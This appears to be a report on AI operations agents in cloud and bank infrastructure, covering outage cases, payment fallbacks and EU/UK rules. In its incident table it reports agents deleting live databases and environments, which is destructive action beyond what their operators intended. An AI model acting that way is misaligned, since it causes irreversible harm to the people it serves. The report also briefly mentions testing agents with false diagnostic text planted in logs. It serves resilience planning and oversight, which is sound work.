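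*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed people said Wall Street executives had privately blamed rushed patches for the banks' outages when speaking to members of Congress. The Next Web, which published the article, had not verified this. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team gave a similar explanation to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. This explanation does not necessarily contradict JPMorgan's statement, since a bad patch is also a software bug, but the bank has not said that a patch was involved.

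Microsoft's outage is a poor fit for the claim. The fix that introduced the defect was four months old and had gone through a slow, staged release. Microsoft did not describe it as a security patch. In the FAA's case, someone had installed new equipment, which is a technical change but not evidence of a rush to repair software.

Patching has increased. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. More patches mean more outages, even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outage at a firm that installs it. The firm's chance of at least one outage is then 1.7% in a month with 170 patches and 13% in a month with 1,400. If haste also doubles the risk of each patch, the chance in the month with 1,400 patches rises to about 24%.

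That makes the officials' theory plausible as a general trend, but it doesn't show what caused a particular outage. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a firm that installs patches on 20 days out of 30 should expect two thirds of its outages to fall on patching days even if the patches are harmless. A better test would compare the outage rate on machines that had received a patch with the rate on similar machines still waiting for it.

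Many of the experts who support the theory also sell security products or invest in companies that do. They may still be right, and their firms see many patches fail, but none of them published figures on failures. In The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a security firm, counts 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Some exploitation goes undetected, and a flaw can become dangerous after its disclosure, but many patches could probably still wait for a full test while engineers deal with the urgent ones.

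None of these reports attributes an outage to an operations agent. AI found some of the flaws, but people or conventional tools installed the patches. Faster patching would still make an agent's work harder, because the best models can pick out a faulty change from a short list, but a firm that has just installed hundreds of patches would give the agent a long one.

### Why outage reports cannot give a failure rate

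Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The newspaper's sources described two outages and called them foreseeable. Both statements can be true, but a failure rate cannot be calculated from them because nobody has published how many changes the tools made.

Suppose that engineers at a large company make a million production changes in a year and cause 50 outages, while agents cause two. The engineers' rate is 0.005% per change. The agents' rate depends entirely on the missing number:

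| Changes made by agents | Outages | Rate per change | Compared with engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | Four times as high |
| 40,000 | 2 | 0.005% | The same |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.002% | Less than half as high |

Even if the number of changes were known, two outages would be too few to compare the agents' outage rate reliably with the engineers'. At 95% confidence, an observed count of two is consistent with an expected count anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2. If the agents had made 10,000 changes, their true rate could be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.07%, which includes the engineers' rate of 0.005%.

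The changes would also have to be comparable. An operator may give agents only routine work, which would make them look safer than engineers who handle the difficult cases. Or engineers may turn to an agent when they are already stuck, which would make it look worse. Comparisons with scripts have the same problem, because a company usually writes a script for a task only after people have done it many times and know how it can fail.

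Public reports are a biased sample of outages. The Cost Explorer failure produced no customer inquiries, yet it received worldwide coverage because an AI tool was involved. If an engineer had deleted the same environment by hand, probably few people outside AWS would have heard about it. But companies that sell agents have a reason to attribute the agents' failures to something else, and most have no need to publish anything about a small outage.

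Reports of outages include almost no near misses. If reviewers stop nine out of ten harmful commands, the public can learn of only the tenth. People could learn a great deal from the other nine about the agent's judgement and how much depends on the reviewers. AWS could learn this from its new peer reviews by recording how often reviewers reject agents' changes and how often they reject engineers' changes.

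Any count of AI failures depends on how whoever is counting assigns causes. If Amazon classifies the Kiro outage as user error, it will count no AI failure, while a newspaper that classifies it as AI error will count one. Operators can avoid this dispute by recording, for every change, who or what proposed it, who approved it, which permissions it used and what happened afterwards. Anyone could then calculate the failure rate under either definition.

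### The cases compared

These seven outages appear in order of date.

| Outage | Trigger | Authority held | Missing check | Spread | Recovery | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent deleted a database | Change live data | Separate test and live databases | One customer | Rollback | Customer, with the deletion confirmed by Replit |
| AWS DNS, October 2025 | Two programs updated one record | Rewrite DNS records | Age of the plan at the moment of writing | Many services that relied on one region | Manual repair, then over 14 hours in all | AWS |
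| Kiro, December 2025 | Agent reportedly deleted an environment | An engineer's permissions | Second approval | One service in one region | 13 hours | Unnamed employees, with the cause disputed by Amazon |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Blank value read as "all" | Withdraw prefixes | Limit on the number | About 1,100 prefixes | About six hours | Haranas, citing Cloudflare |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent deleted a database | A credential that allowed deletion | Confirmation, and backups kept elsewhere | One firm and its clients | Data recovered by the hosting provider | Customer |
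| Google London, October 2026 | Cable fault | Start the generators | Breaker position | One zone, including banks | Six to eight hours | Google Cloud for the cause, press for the effects |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Heavy load exposed an old defect | Move traffic between servers | Load tests on newer machines, and working containment | Global | New update, almost 24 hours | Microsoft |

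## Keeping payments available when automation fails

A payment passes through systems that belong to several companies, and a failure in any of them can stop it. Banks therefore need ways to keep payments moving while their main system is down. These have to work even if an operations agent caused the failure or has also stopped working.

### A card payment and an instant transfer

When a customer pays by card in a shop, the terminal sends a request to the acquirer, the company that handles card payments for the shop. The acquirer forwards it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the customer's bank. The issuer checks the card and the balance, reserves the money in its ledger (its record of what each account holds) and sends back an approval. The shop hands over the goods, but it receives the money only later, during settlement, when the issuer pays the acquirer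 and the acquirer pays the shop.

In an instant bank transfer, the sender's bank reserves the money and sends an instruction to an instant-payment system, which checks whether the recipient's bank can accept the payment. If it can, the system moves the money between the two banks within seconds, and the recipient can spend it at once.

The euro area's central banks run one such system, called TIPS, alongside T2, which settles large payments between banks. On 27 February 2025, defective hardware stopped T2 and a related system for securities, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025) by ESMA, the EU markets regulator. The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026) says the outage lasted seven hours and delayed salaries and welfare payments for thousands of people. Reuters' *New doubts over digital-euro plan after ECB outage* (2025) reports that it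 lasted that long partly because technicians at first misdiagnosed the fault. The same day, the payment firm Juni's status page, *Incident in TIPS affecting EUR & SEK payments* (2025), passed on a warning of slow and rejected instant payments in TIPS. A bank that planned to use TIPS whenever T2 failed would have found both impaired.

### Availability of the whole chain

Suppose a card payment needs five components: the terminal's connection, the acquirer, the card network, the issuer's approval software and the issuer's ledger. If each works 99.99% of the time and they fail independently, the chain works for

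0.9999⁵ ≈ 99.95%

of the time. That allows about 263 minutes of downtime a year, five times as much as one component alone.

Real banks have had far more than 263 minutes of outages a year. Finextra's *Monzo develops backup bank to cover outages* cites parliamentary figures of at least 803 hours of technology outages at nine British banks and building societies over two years. That is about 45 hours per bank per year, ten times as much, though not every outage stopped payments. Many failures are also partial. During a three-day outage at Barclays, 56% of online payments failed.

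A shared cloud region breaks the assumption of independence, with a result that may seem surprising. If all five components fail only when the region fails, they are all down at the same time, and the chain loses about 53 minutes a year instead of 263. The harm is to the backup. Two independent payment routes, each available 99.99% of the time, would both be down for only

0.0001² × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 0.3 seconds

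a year. If both depend on the same region and fail only with it, they are both down for 53 minutes, and the second route adds nothing. Carrying cards from two banks may not help either. After the power failure in Google's London region, King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, listed customers of five banks among those who reported problems.

### Failures peculiar to payments

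Suppose a terminal requests £40, the issuer approves the payment, and the reply gets lost. The terminal cannot determine whether the issuer received the request. If it sends a new request, the customer may pay £80. If it abandons the payment, the customer may have paid for goods that the shop will not hand over. An agent could cause many such cases by restarting payment software. At 100 payments a second, each taking two seconds, a restart leaves about 200 payments with unknown outcomes.

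A faulty switch-over can leave two ledgers active at once. Suppose the main system loses contact with the monitoring software but keeps approving payments. An AI agent mistakes the lost contact for a system failure and switches on the backup. A customer with £100 could now spend £80 through each system. Both ledgers would show £20 left, although the customer would be £60 overdrawn.

Payment messages can also be lost between banks. For example, the sender's bank deducts £500 from their account, but the instruction never reaches the recipient's bank. Both banks' systems look healthy, so the banks may not notice until a customer complains.

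The most dangerous failure may be a service that responds normally but records the wrong balances or recipients. The service is fully available, but every minute it runs adds more errors to correct. The right response may be to stop it, as with the address book that exposes private contacts.

### Why a rollback does not bring the money back

Rolling back faulty payment software prevents further mistakes but does not reverse incorrect payments that have already settled. Reversing each one requires a new payment from the recipient, who may already have spent the money.

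Restoring old data can erase the record of completed payments. Suppose a bank saves a copy of its ledger at 9:00, a customer transfers £200 at 9:05, and an agent restores the copy at 9:10. The customer's account shows the £200 again, but the recipient has it too. If the customer spends it again, the bank is £200 short. An agent allowed to roll back payment software should therefore not be allowed to restore a ledger or resend payments.

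A card payment leaves more time to correct a mistake than an instant transfer does, because the issuer can cancel the reservation of funds before settlement. Any check on an instant transfer has to happen before the payment leaves the bank.

### Protections and their limits

The usual protection against duplicate charges is a unique identifier for each payment. The terminal sends the same identifier when it retries, and the issuer returns its first response instead of charging again. Matching the amount and time would not be enough, because a customer may buy two identical coffees. This protection fails if the software creates a new identifier for the retry, or if a backup system takes over without the list of recent identifiers.

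Reconciliation means comparing the records of different systems to find missing, duplicate or incorrect payments. It finds errors after they have happened, and it needs at least one record known to be correct.

In stand-in authorisation, another system approves payments when the usual one cannot. The British bank Monzo does this with a backup called Monzo Stand-in, which runs on Google Cloud, while its main system runs on AWS. The backup has its own code because Monzo considers a bug at least as likely as a cloud failure to cause an outage. It has 18 services, against more than 3,000 in the main system according to AWS's *Monzo case study*, and costs about 1% as much to run.

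The main system continually copies balances and card details to the backup. While in use, the backup logs each decision, and once the main system can, it applies the log exactly as written. A shared identifier links the two copies of a payment so that the backup does not count it twice. The copied balances can be slightly out of date, so the backup may approve a payment that takes a customer into an unapproved overdraft. Monzo accepts this small risk because if it kept the two systems perfectly matched, a failure of either could stop both.

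Monzo first switched on the whole backup for all its customers during an outage of about an hour in August 2024. Crowdfund Insider's *UK’s Digital Bank Monzo Rolls Out Backup Banking Platform Following Outage* reports that the bank has since used it again. Essential functions mostly kept working, but StatusCake, a company that sells website monitoring, notes that some customers saw transfers and balances behave unexpectedly.

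If the shop has no connection at all, the card's chip can approve a purchase. The customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the terminal stores the payment until the connection returns. Sweden has expanded this option since 1 July 2026 under an agreement that the Riksbank, its central bank, describes in *Offline payments*. The agreement aims to cover food, medicine and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days.

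The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) describes the limits on these payments. The card issuer bears the risk on offline purchases up to a ceiling, which the card networks were to set at 2,000 kronor or more. The chip also caps total offline spending at an amount that should cover at least a household's essential purchases for a week. Contactless payments do not work offline, and most cardholders under 18 are excluded. Swish, Sweden's mobile payment service, has no offline version yet, though the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) says work on one has begun.

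*Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70% said a day-long outage at their country's largest payment provider would seriously threaten financial stability, but 92% had no offline payments or only limited ones.

The last fallback is for staff to run the system without the agent. They need their own credentials, written instructions and regular practice. They can operate the switches, but they cannot process payments by hand as fast as the software does. If 20 employees each process 30 urgent payments an hour, they complete 600, while a system that handles 100 payments a second completes 360,000. Staff therefore have to reserve manual processing for the payments that would do the most harm if they were late.

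### Testing against an impact tolerance

An impact tolerance is the longest or largest disruption to an important service that a firm has decided is acceptable. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has set one for the whole financial system, under which payments should go through by the end of the day they are due. That is far too late for a customer at a till, so a bank may need a tolerance of an hour or two for card payments.

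Firms test themselves against severe but plausible scenarios, such as the loss of a cloud region on payday. Tabletop discussions can show whether managers know who decides what, but a firm can only test whether its backup works by moving real or simulated payments onto it. Monzo always keeps a small number of customers on its backup, which shows that the software works but not that it could handle all customers.

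Banks should judge their drills by the slowest recovery as well as the average. A bank with a two-hour tolerance might take 40, 45, 50 and 130 minutes to restore payments in four drills. The average is 66 minutes, but one drill exceeded the tolerance. Banks also have to measure from when customers lose the service, because managers may spend an hour deciding whether to switch.

Fault injection tests how a system responds to a specific failure. The digital bank Nubank shut down more than 900 cloud machines during a test in Mexico while running artificial traffic, according to a customer statement published by AWS. Such a test would not show how the bank handles wrong balances unless someone also put incorrect records in a test ledger.

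### What exercises and reviews have found

The Bank of England's 2022 test concerned wrong data rather than lost service. In the scenario, attackers helped by an insider changed the recipients of retail payments at two firms, and the firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) urged firms to test whether they could reroute payments safely and at scale, and check that their fallback systems had enough capacity. It also called on firms to prepare reconciliation tools in advance and settle how the industry would make urgent decisions out of hours. If payments could not go through, emergency cash or larger overdrafts could reduce the harm to customers.

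The test also strengthened the case for exceptions to the end-of-day tolerance. The committee now accepts that rushing to meet the deadline can do more harm than missing it, and that a firm may be unable to recover until a supplier does. The test was a paper exercise, so it checked plans but not systems.

The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test covered payments and securities trades between financial firms. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that participants modelled and responded to an attack well but did not fully understand the impact tolerance, or how their own decisions could destabilise the system. The next test began in April 2026 and concerns the loss of a cloud provider and other suppliers. Its findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page.

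Reviews of real failures examine payment systems more directly. After five incidents in the euro area's settlement services in 2020, an independent review found 40 problems, 17 of them high priority, including weaknesses in change management and in the testing of switch-overs. BTW Media reports that the central banks drew up 155 corrective actions and had completed all but one by July 2025. These actions did not remove the risk from software updates. A year later, one update caused two short outages of the T2 settlement service within eight days. The second lasted about 40 minutes, far less than the seven-hour outage in 2025.

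### Agents in banks, and the providers behind them

Public accounts of AI agents in payment operations mostly come from vendors. AWS publishes statements from customers of its DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems:

| Firm | Reported use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Nubank | Collects evidence during recovery tests and writes the reports | Full tests in 40 minutes, covering 116 of more than 300 critical business processes |
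| Banco Bmg | Investigates live incidents | Can handle over 350 a day |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Diagnosed a copy of a complex network and identity fault | Cause found in under 15 minutes |
| Applied Data Finance, a lender | Checks recovery drills before and while they run | Drill time cut from 150 to 102 minutes |

Cyber Daily's *CBA tests AWS frontier AI agent that acts like a DevOps engineer* (2025) notes that the Australian trial took place outside the live system. None of the four accounts describes an agent that repairs a payment system by itself, and the agents' authority seems closest to L2. Nubank's and Banco Bmg's figures measure speed or volume, not how often the agent was right. Nubank also uses its agent's reports as evidence for regulators. A separate count of test payments sent and completed would show whether those reports had missed any failures.

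An agent also depends on whoever supplies its model. In the speech *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, Financial Policy Committee member Oakes says that financial firms generally rely on outside providers for AI, especially for the most powerful models. Those providers can have outages too. Haranas lists several at Anthropic in August 2026, and says Microsoft's November outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic, among others.

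A model provider's average availability can overstate how often the agent will be available during a bank outage. If the provider is down 0.5% of the time and its failures are unrelated to the bank's, the agent will be unavailable in about one bank outage in 200. If the bank and the provider use the same cloud region, the agent will be unavailable every time that region fails.

Even when a model is running, its safeguards may block the task. EY's *When AI breaks containment, can we still control the response?* describes how Hugging Face, while investigating the attack on its systems in July 2026, found that the safeguards on some hosted models restricted its analysis of attack commands. The company used an open model on its own equipment instead. A bank could keep such a model in reserve, as long as it runs outside the region that the main agent needs.

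### A drill without the agent, its model or the main cloud

Suppose a bank runs its payment system and its operations agent in one cloud region, and the agent's model provider uses the same region. The bank also runs a small backup with another cloud company. It handles 100 card payments a second and has a two-hour impact tolerance for cards and transfers. The drill begins at 5 p.m. on a Friday with the loss of the whole region.

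| Minutes | Who decides | Decision | What customers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody yet | Outside test payments fail, and the monitoring company phones an engineer | Use cash, or buy offline where shops allow it |
| 10 | Duty manager | Revoke the agent's write access and start the manual procedure | No change |
| 20 | Head of payments, or a named deputy | Disconnect the main system from the payment networks | No change |
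| 25 | Head of payments | Connect the backup for cards | Spend up to £100 at a time, withdraw cash and check balances |
| 45 | Head of payments | Open transfers after checking which ones have already settled | Also send up to £500 to existing payees |
| 240 | Duty manager and head of payments | The region returns, but the main system stays disconnected until staff have checked it | No change |

Staff disconnect the main system first so that two ledgers are not active at once. They must be able to do this from equipment outside the lost region, such as the bank's own data centre. They also revoke the agent's access, because it might otherwise restart when the region recovers and continue a repair it had planned four hours earlier.

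Transfers return 35 minutes after the duty manager decides to switch, so the bank would still meet its tolerance if that decision came 85 minutes into the outage. Waiting longer for the region to recover would leave too little time to switch. The duty manager therefore needs authority to act without first reaching a senior executive on a Friday evening.

If the backup's balances are three seconds old when the region fails, they omit about 300 approved payments. These payments average £30, so customers could spend up to £9,000 twice. Another ten minutes of checking would reduce that risk but stop 60,000 payments, so the bank should probably accept the loss.

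Once the region is back, staff compare the main ledger, the backup's log and the payment networks' records:

| Where the payment appears | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Backup and network | The backup approved it during the outage | Add it to the main ledger once |
| Main ledger only | The bank reserved or deducted the money, but the payment never left | Confirm with the network, then return the money |
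| Network only | The bank lost its own record | Find the customer's account and add the payment |
| Main ledger twice, network once | A retry or the backup's log created a duplicate | Remove one entry |

Payments that shops accepted offline may arrive days later, so staff need to compare the records again when they do. Scheduled payments, such as salaries, need a separate check before anyone sends them again. The agent can help sort mismatches with read-only access, but it should regain write access only after staff have deleted its unfinished plans and it has taken fresh readings of the system.

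## Laws and supervisory requirements

Banks test their backups partly because supervisors require it. These continuity rules apply whatever software a bank uses, so they cover the effects of mistakes made by an AI operations agent, a script or an engineer. The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose, and most agents that repair cloud services probably fall outside its strictest rules.

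### Safety components of critical digital infrastructure

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of electricity, gas, heat and water.

Recital 55 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, defines critical digital infrastructure by reference to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 EU law on essential services. The directive's list includes cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points, DNS providers and public telecoms networks. Banking is listed separately, so a bank's own payment software is probably not critical digital infrastructure under the Act, though the cloud region it runs in may be.

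Under the recital, as published by DATUREX, a system is a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, people's health and safety, or property, and if the infrastructure can function without it. Components used only for cybersecurity do not qualify.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, published in May 2026, interpret these rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the draft treats an AI system used in infrastructure as high-risk only if it is a safety component, it helps to run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a national government has designated its operator a critical entity under the 2022 directive.

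The requirement for a designated operator means that the same fire-alarm software could be high-risk in one data centre but not in an identical one whose operator is undesignated. *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), by Modulos, which sells AI-compliance software, argues that this requirement is not clearly in the Act. The objection is reasonable because the Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which describes facilities and systems rather than the firms that run them. A court could therefore find that an undesignated operator's system is high-risk.

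Designation has also been slow. Most governments had not yet implemented the directive in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. McCann FitzGerald notes that operators need not disclose their designation and can simply demand high-risk compliance in their contracts, so a supplier may not know whether a customer is on the list.

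### Three systems classified

| System | Likely status under the draft | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm controller | High-risk | The operator is not a designated critical entity |
| Cooling optimiser | Not high-risk | The system also has the job of preventing dangerous overheating |
| Incident-repair agent | Not high-risk | The agent can change or supervise equipment that protects people or property |

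The fire-alarm controller is the easiest system to classify because recital 55 names it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page adds that none of the Act's exemptions for minor or preparatory tasks apply to the controller.

A cooling optimiser is probably outside the high-risk category because the draft excludes systems that improve performance, efficiency or cost without directly protecting anything. A system that runs the cooling also does not fit the recital's description of a component that the infrastructure can function without, because servers need cooling.

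But there is a case for treating AI that controls cooling as a safety component. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a component can meet the Act's definition either because it is intended to serve a safety function or because its failure would be dangerous. Under the Act's separate rules for regulated products, the draft counts an efficiency optimiser in a household gas appliance as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. A cooling failure can damage servers, which are property. The argument is weak if a separate cut-out protects the hall whatever the AI does, and stronger if the AI is the only protection. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes that the 2026 amendments to the Act also changed the definition of a safety component,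 which is another reason to check the final wording.

A supplier's marketing can also affect whether a system is classed as high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* warns that a contractual disclaimer does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the supplier's own materials encourage a high-risk use. For example, a cooling optimiser could become high-risk if its supplier advertises it as protection against fire.

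The closest examples to the repair agent on the Commission's page are systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load, all of which are outside the category. The page gives no example of an agent that restarts or reconfigures a live service. Modulos notes that the draft excludes a forecasting system for electricity grids because the link to physical harm is too indirect, even though a malfunction could disturb the supply. On that reasoning, an agent that stopped card payments for a day would also be outside. An agent that repairs a network carrying emergency calls is a harder case, because a mistake could lead to deaths without damaging anything physical.

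Write access to the fire-alarm controller could make a repair agent high-risk, because the draft's list of safety functions includes supervising another system that performs a safety function. Splitting the work among several agents would not change this, because linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system, according to a passage Modulos quotes.

The effect of the authority level on classification is less clear. Addleshaw Goddard reports that having a person in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Yet the Commission's page excludes a system that predicts power cuts partly because it only warns operators and cannot act by itself. The page also gives two nearly identical examples of software that detects anomalies in a power grid's data to support human decisions, one high-risk and the other not. An operator that moves an agent from L2 to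 L4 should therefore classify it again.

### Duties from 2 December 2027

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains how the duties differ by role. The provider, usually the developer, must assess and reduce the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system meets the requirements and register it. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it. An operator that builds its own agent for a high-risk purpose from a general-purpose language model becomes a provider and takes on the larger set of duties.

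The Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. A person need not approve each action, so L4 authority is possible in principle. Providers must also report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act therefore recognises lost service as a harm, but the reporting duty covers only systems already classed as high-risk.

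Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them, according to McCann FitzGerald. An operator that replaces the model inside its agent could lose the exemption if the replacement counts as a significant design change.

Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, after missing two deadlines in 2025. Providers preparing now have no finished harmonised standard for risk management or cybersecurity.

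### DORA and changes made by an agent

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation that has applied to banks, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers their information technology in general, including any AI agent that can affect those systems.

DORA requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. This applies both when a bank installs a new version of its agent and when the agent changes the payment system. DORA's detailed rules also require the people or teams who approve a change to be independent of those who request it and carry it out. An L4 agent that plans, approves and executes its own repair would have difficulty meeting that requirement. A bank could argue that staff approved every repair within the action envelope when they approved the envelope itself, but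 neither DORA nor its detailed rules specify whether that is enough. The rules are less strict for emergency changes, though the bank must still document and reassess them afterwards.

Incident reporting rules apply whatever caused the failure. Suppose an AI agent's repair stops a bank's payments at 9:00, staff notice at 9:10, and they classify the incident as major at 11:00. The bank has four hours from classification, until 15:00, to notify its supervisor. It must submit a fuller report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report, including the root cause, within a month of the fuller one. The bank can explain the cause fully only if it kept a record of the agent's commands and the telemetry the agent used.

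Firms must also test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Authorities select some firms for a harder exercise in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems, and these firms must repeat it at least every three years. Testers could plant false diagnostic text in a log to see whether the agent acts on it, but DORA does not specifically require this.

DORA applies to suppliers through contracts and direct oversight. A bank stays responsible when it buys an agent from a supplier. EU supervisors can designate a technology provider as critical, inspect it and recommend changes. They can impose daily penalties if it refuses to provide information or allow inspections. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* counts 19 such providers so far.

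DORA does not apply directly to a data centre that serves hospitals or shops. In the EU, data-centre and cloud companies of any significant size come under NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that also requires backup and recovery plans and reports of significant incidents. Like DORA, it sets no separate test for an AI agent.

### The UK rules in late 2026

The UK has separate rules for financial firms and for the technology companies they depend on. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) require banks and many other firms to identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each and test whether they can stay within it. Since the transition period ended in March 2025, firms should be able to stay within these tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions. They must also keep a written self-assessment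 that regulators can ask to see.

These rules do not mention operations agents, but an agent can cause a firm to exceed a tolerance or help it meet one. A bank that relies on an agent for recovery would have trouble justifying its self-assessment if it had never tested recovery without the agent.

The regime for critical third parties began on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies until July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) lists the first four, which came under the regime on 13 July: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* says that regulators can require these companies to run scenario tests, assess themselves and report incidents, and can have outside experts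 review them.

The UK regime for designated technology providers covers only their systemic services to finance, and banks remain responsible for risks from their suppliers, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Google Cloud had been a designated provider for three months when Google's London data centre lost power in October 2026. A badly connected voltage input caused the outage, but Google Cloud's reporting duties for any services within the regime would have been the same if an AI agent had caused it.

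All four companies supply cloud services, and none is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. If many banks' agents depend on one model company outside the regime, regulators can question each bank about the risk but have less power over the model company. Linklaters says firms will have to give regulators more detail from 2027 about the third parties they rely on, which could at least reveal how many firms depend on the same provider.

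### Official advice

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, as well as two other US agencies. The advice has four principles:

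- understand AI and its particular risks;
- consider whether AI is suitable for the specific use;
- establish governance and testing;
- build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

The web version of CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* gives two examples of risk. A model of a physical process can drift, meaning its predictions get worse as the plant changes, or the AI can bypass a safety procedure. Both risks apply to data-centre cooling. For example, if a data centre replaces its air-cooled servers with liquid-cooled ones, a model trained on the old hall may choose unsafe settings until someone retrains it. The advice is less directly relevant to software that repairs payment services, which is not operational technology.

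Australia has since published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which divides systems of several agents into three tiers by who governs them. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no central authority. The further a system is from single control, the fewer of the necessary safeguards one organisation can apply alone.

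A bank and its cloud provider may each run a repair agent. If the provider's agent moves traffic away from a faulty zone while the bank's agent moves it back, neither company can see or stop both agents. The companies need an agreement on whose agent acts during a shared outage. The Australian government funded Reid and colleagues' research but has not committed to any policy based on it, and the researchers make no policy recommendations.

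### Binding rules and advice compared

| Instrument | Who must act | Evidence required | Human intervention | Who can inspect or penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties (binding from December 2027 for Annex III) | Providers and deployers | Risk assessment, technical documentation, logs and a declaration of conformity | A person must be able to oversee and stop the system | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches |
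| DORA (binding) | Financial firms and critical technology providers | Change records, test results and incident reports | Independent approval of changes, with no explicit rule that a person must approve each one | National supervisors for firms, EU supervisors for critical providers |
| UK operational-resilience rules (binding) | Banks and many other financial firms | Self-assessment and scenario tests | No specific rule for automated actions | PRA and FCA |
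| UK critical-third-party rules (binding) | Four cloud companies so far | Scenario tests, self-assessments and incident reports | No specific rule for automated actions | Bank of England, PRA and FCA |
| CISA and partners' principles (advice) | Nobody, though they address infrastructure operators | None | Recommended | Nobody |
| Reid and colleagues' report (advice) | Nobody, though it addresses organisations that use agents | None | Treated as one safeguard among several | Nobody |

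Non-binding guidance can still have legal effects. A regulator or court may ask why a firm ignored well-known official guidance, and a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

### Rules for outcomes or rules for agents

Suppose the London data centre had been in the EU, and an AI system had replaced the controller that failed to start the generators. The AI system would probably not be high-risk under the draft guidelines, because its purpose would be to keep servers running, not to protect people or equipment from physical harm. Continuity rules would apply to the outage, but they would not have required anyone to show beforehand how often the AI failed to recognise a power cut. If the system used a language model, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would apply to the model's developer, but those rules do not require testing how the model behaves with access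 to a particular data centre.

The Commission is aware of the gap. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's annual review, published on 22 May 2026, mentions proposals to extend the critical-infrastructure category to systems integral to reliability and continuity. The Commission considered any change to the list premature, so it decided only to monitor the issue.

The argument for technology-neutral rules is that an outage does customers the same harm whatever caused it. Ordinary automation caused the DNS failure at AWS and the lost addresses at Cloudflare, so a rule limited to AI would not have covered either. Firms might also relabel AI agents as scripts to avoid such a rule. Regulators already enforce general duties. In December 2022, the FCA and PRA fined the bank TSB £48.65 million over a failed move to a new computer system that left customers unable to use their accounts.

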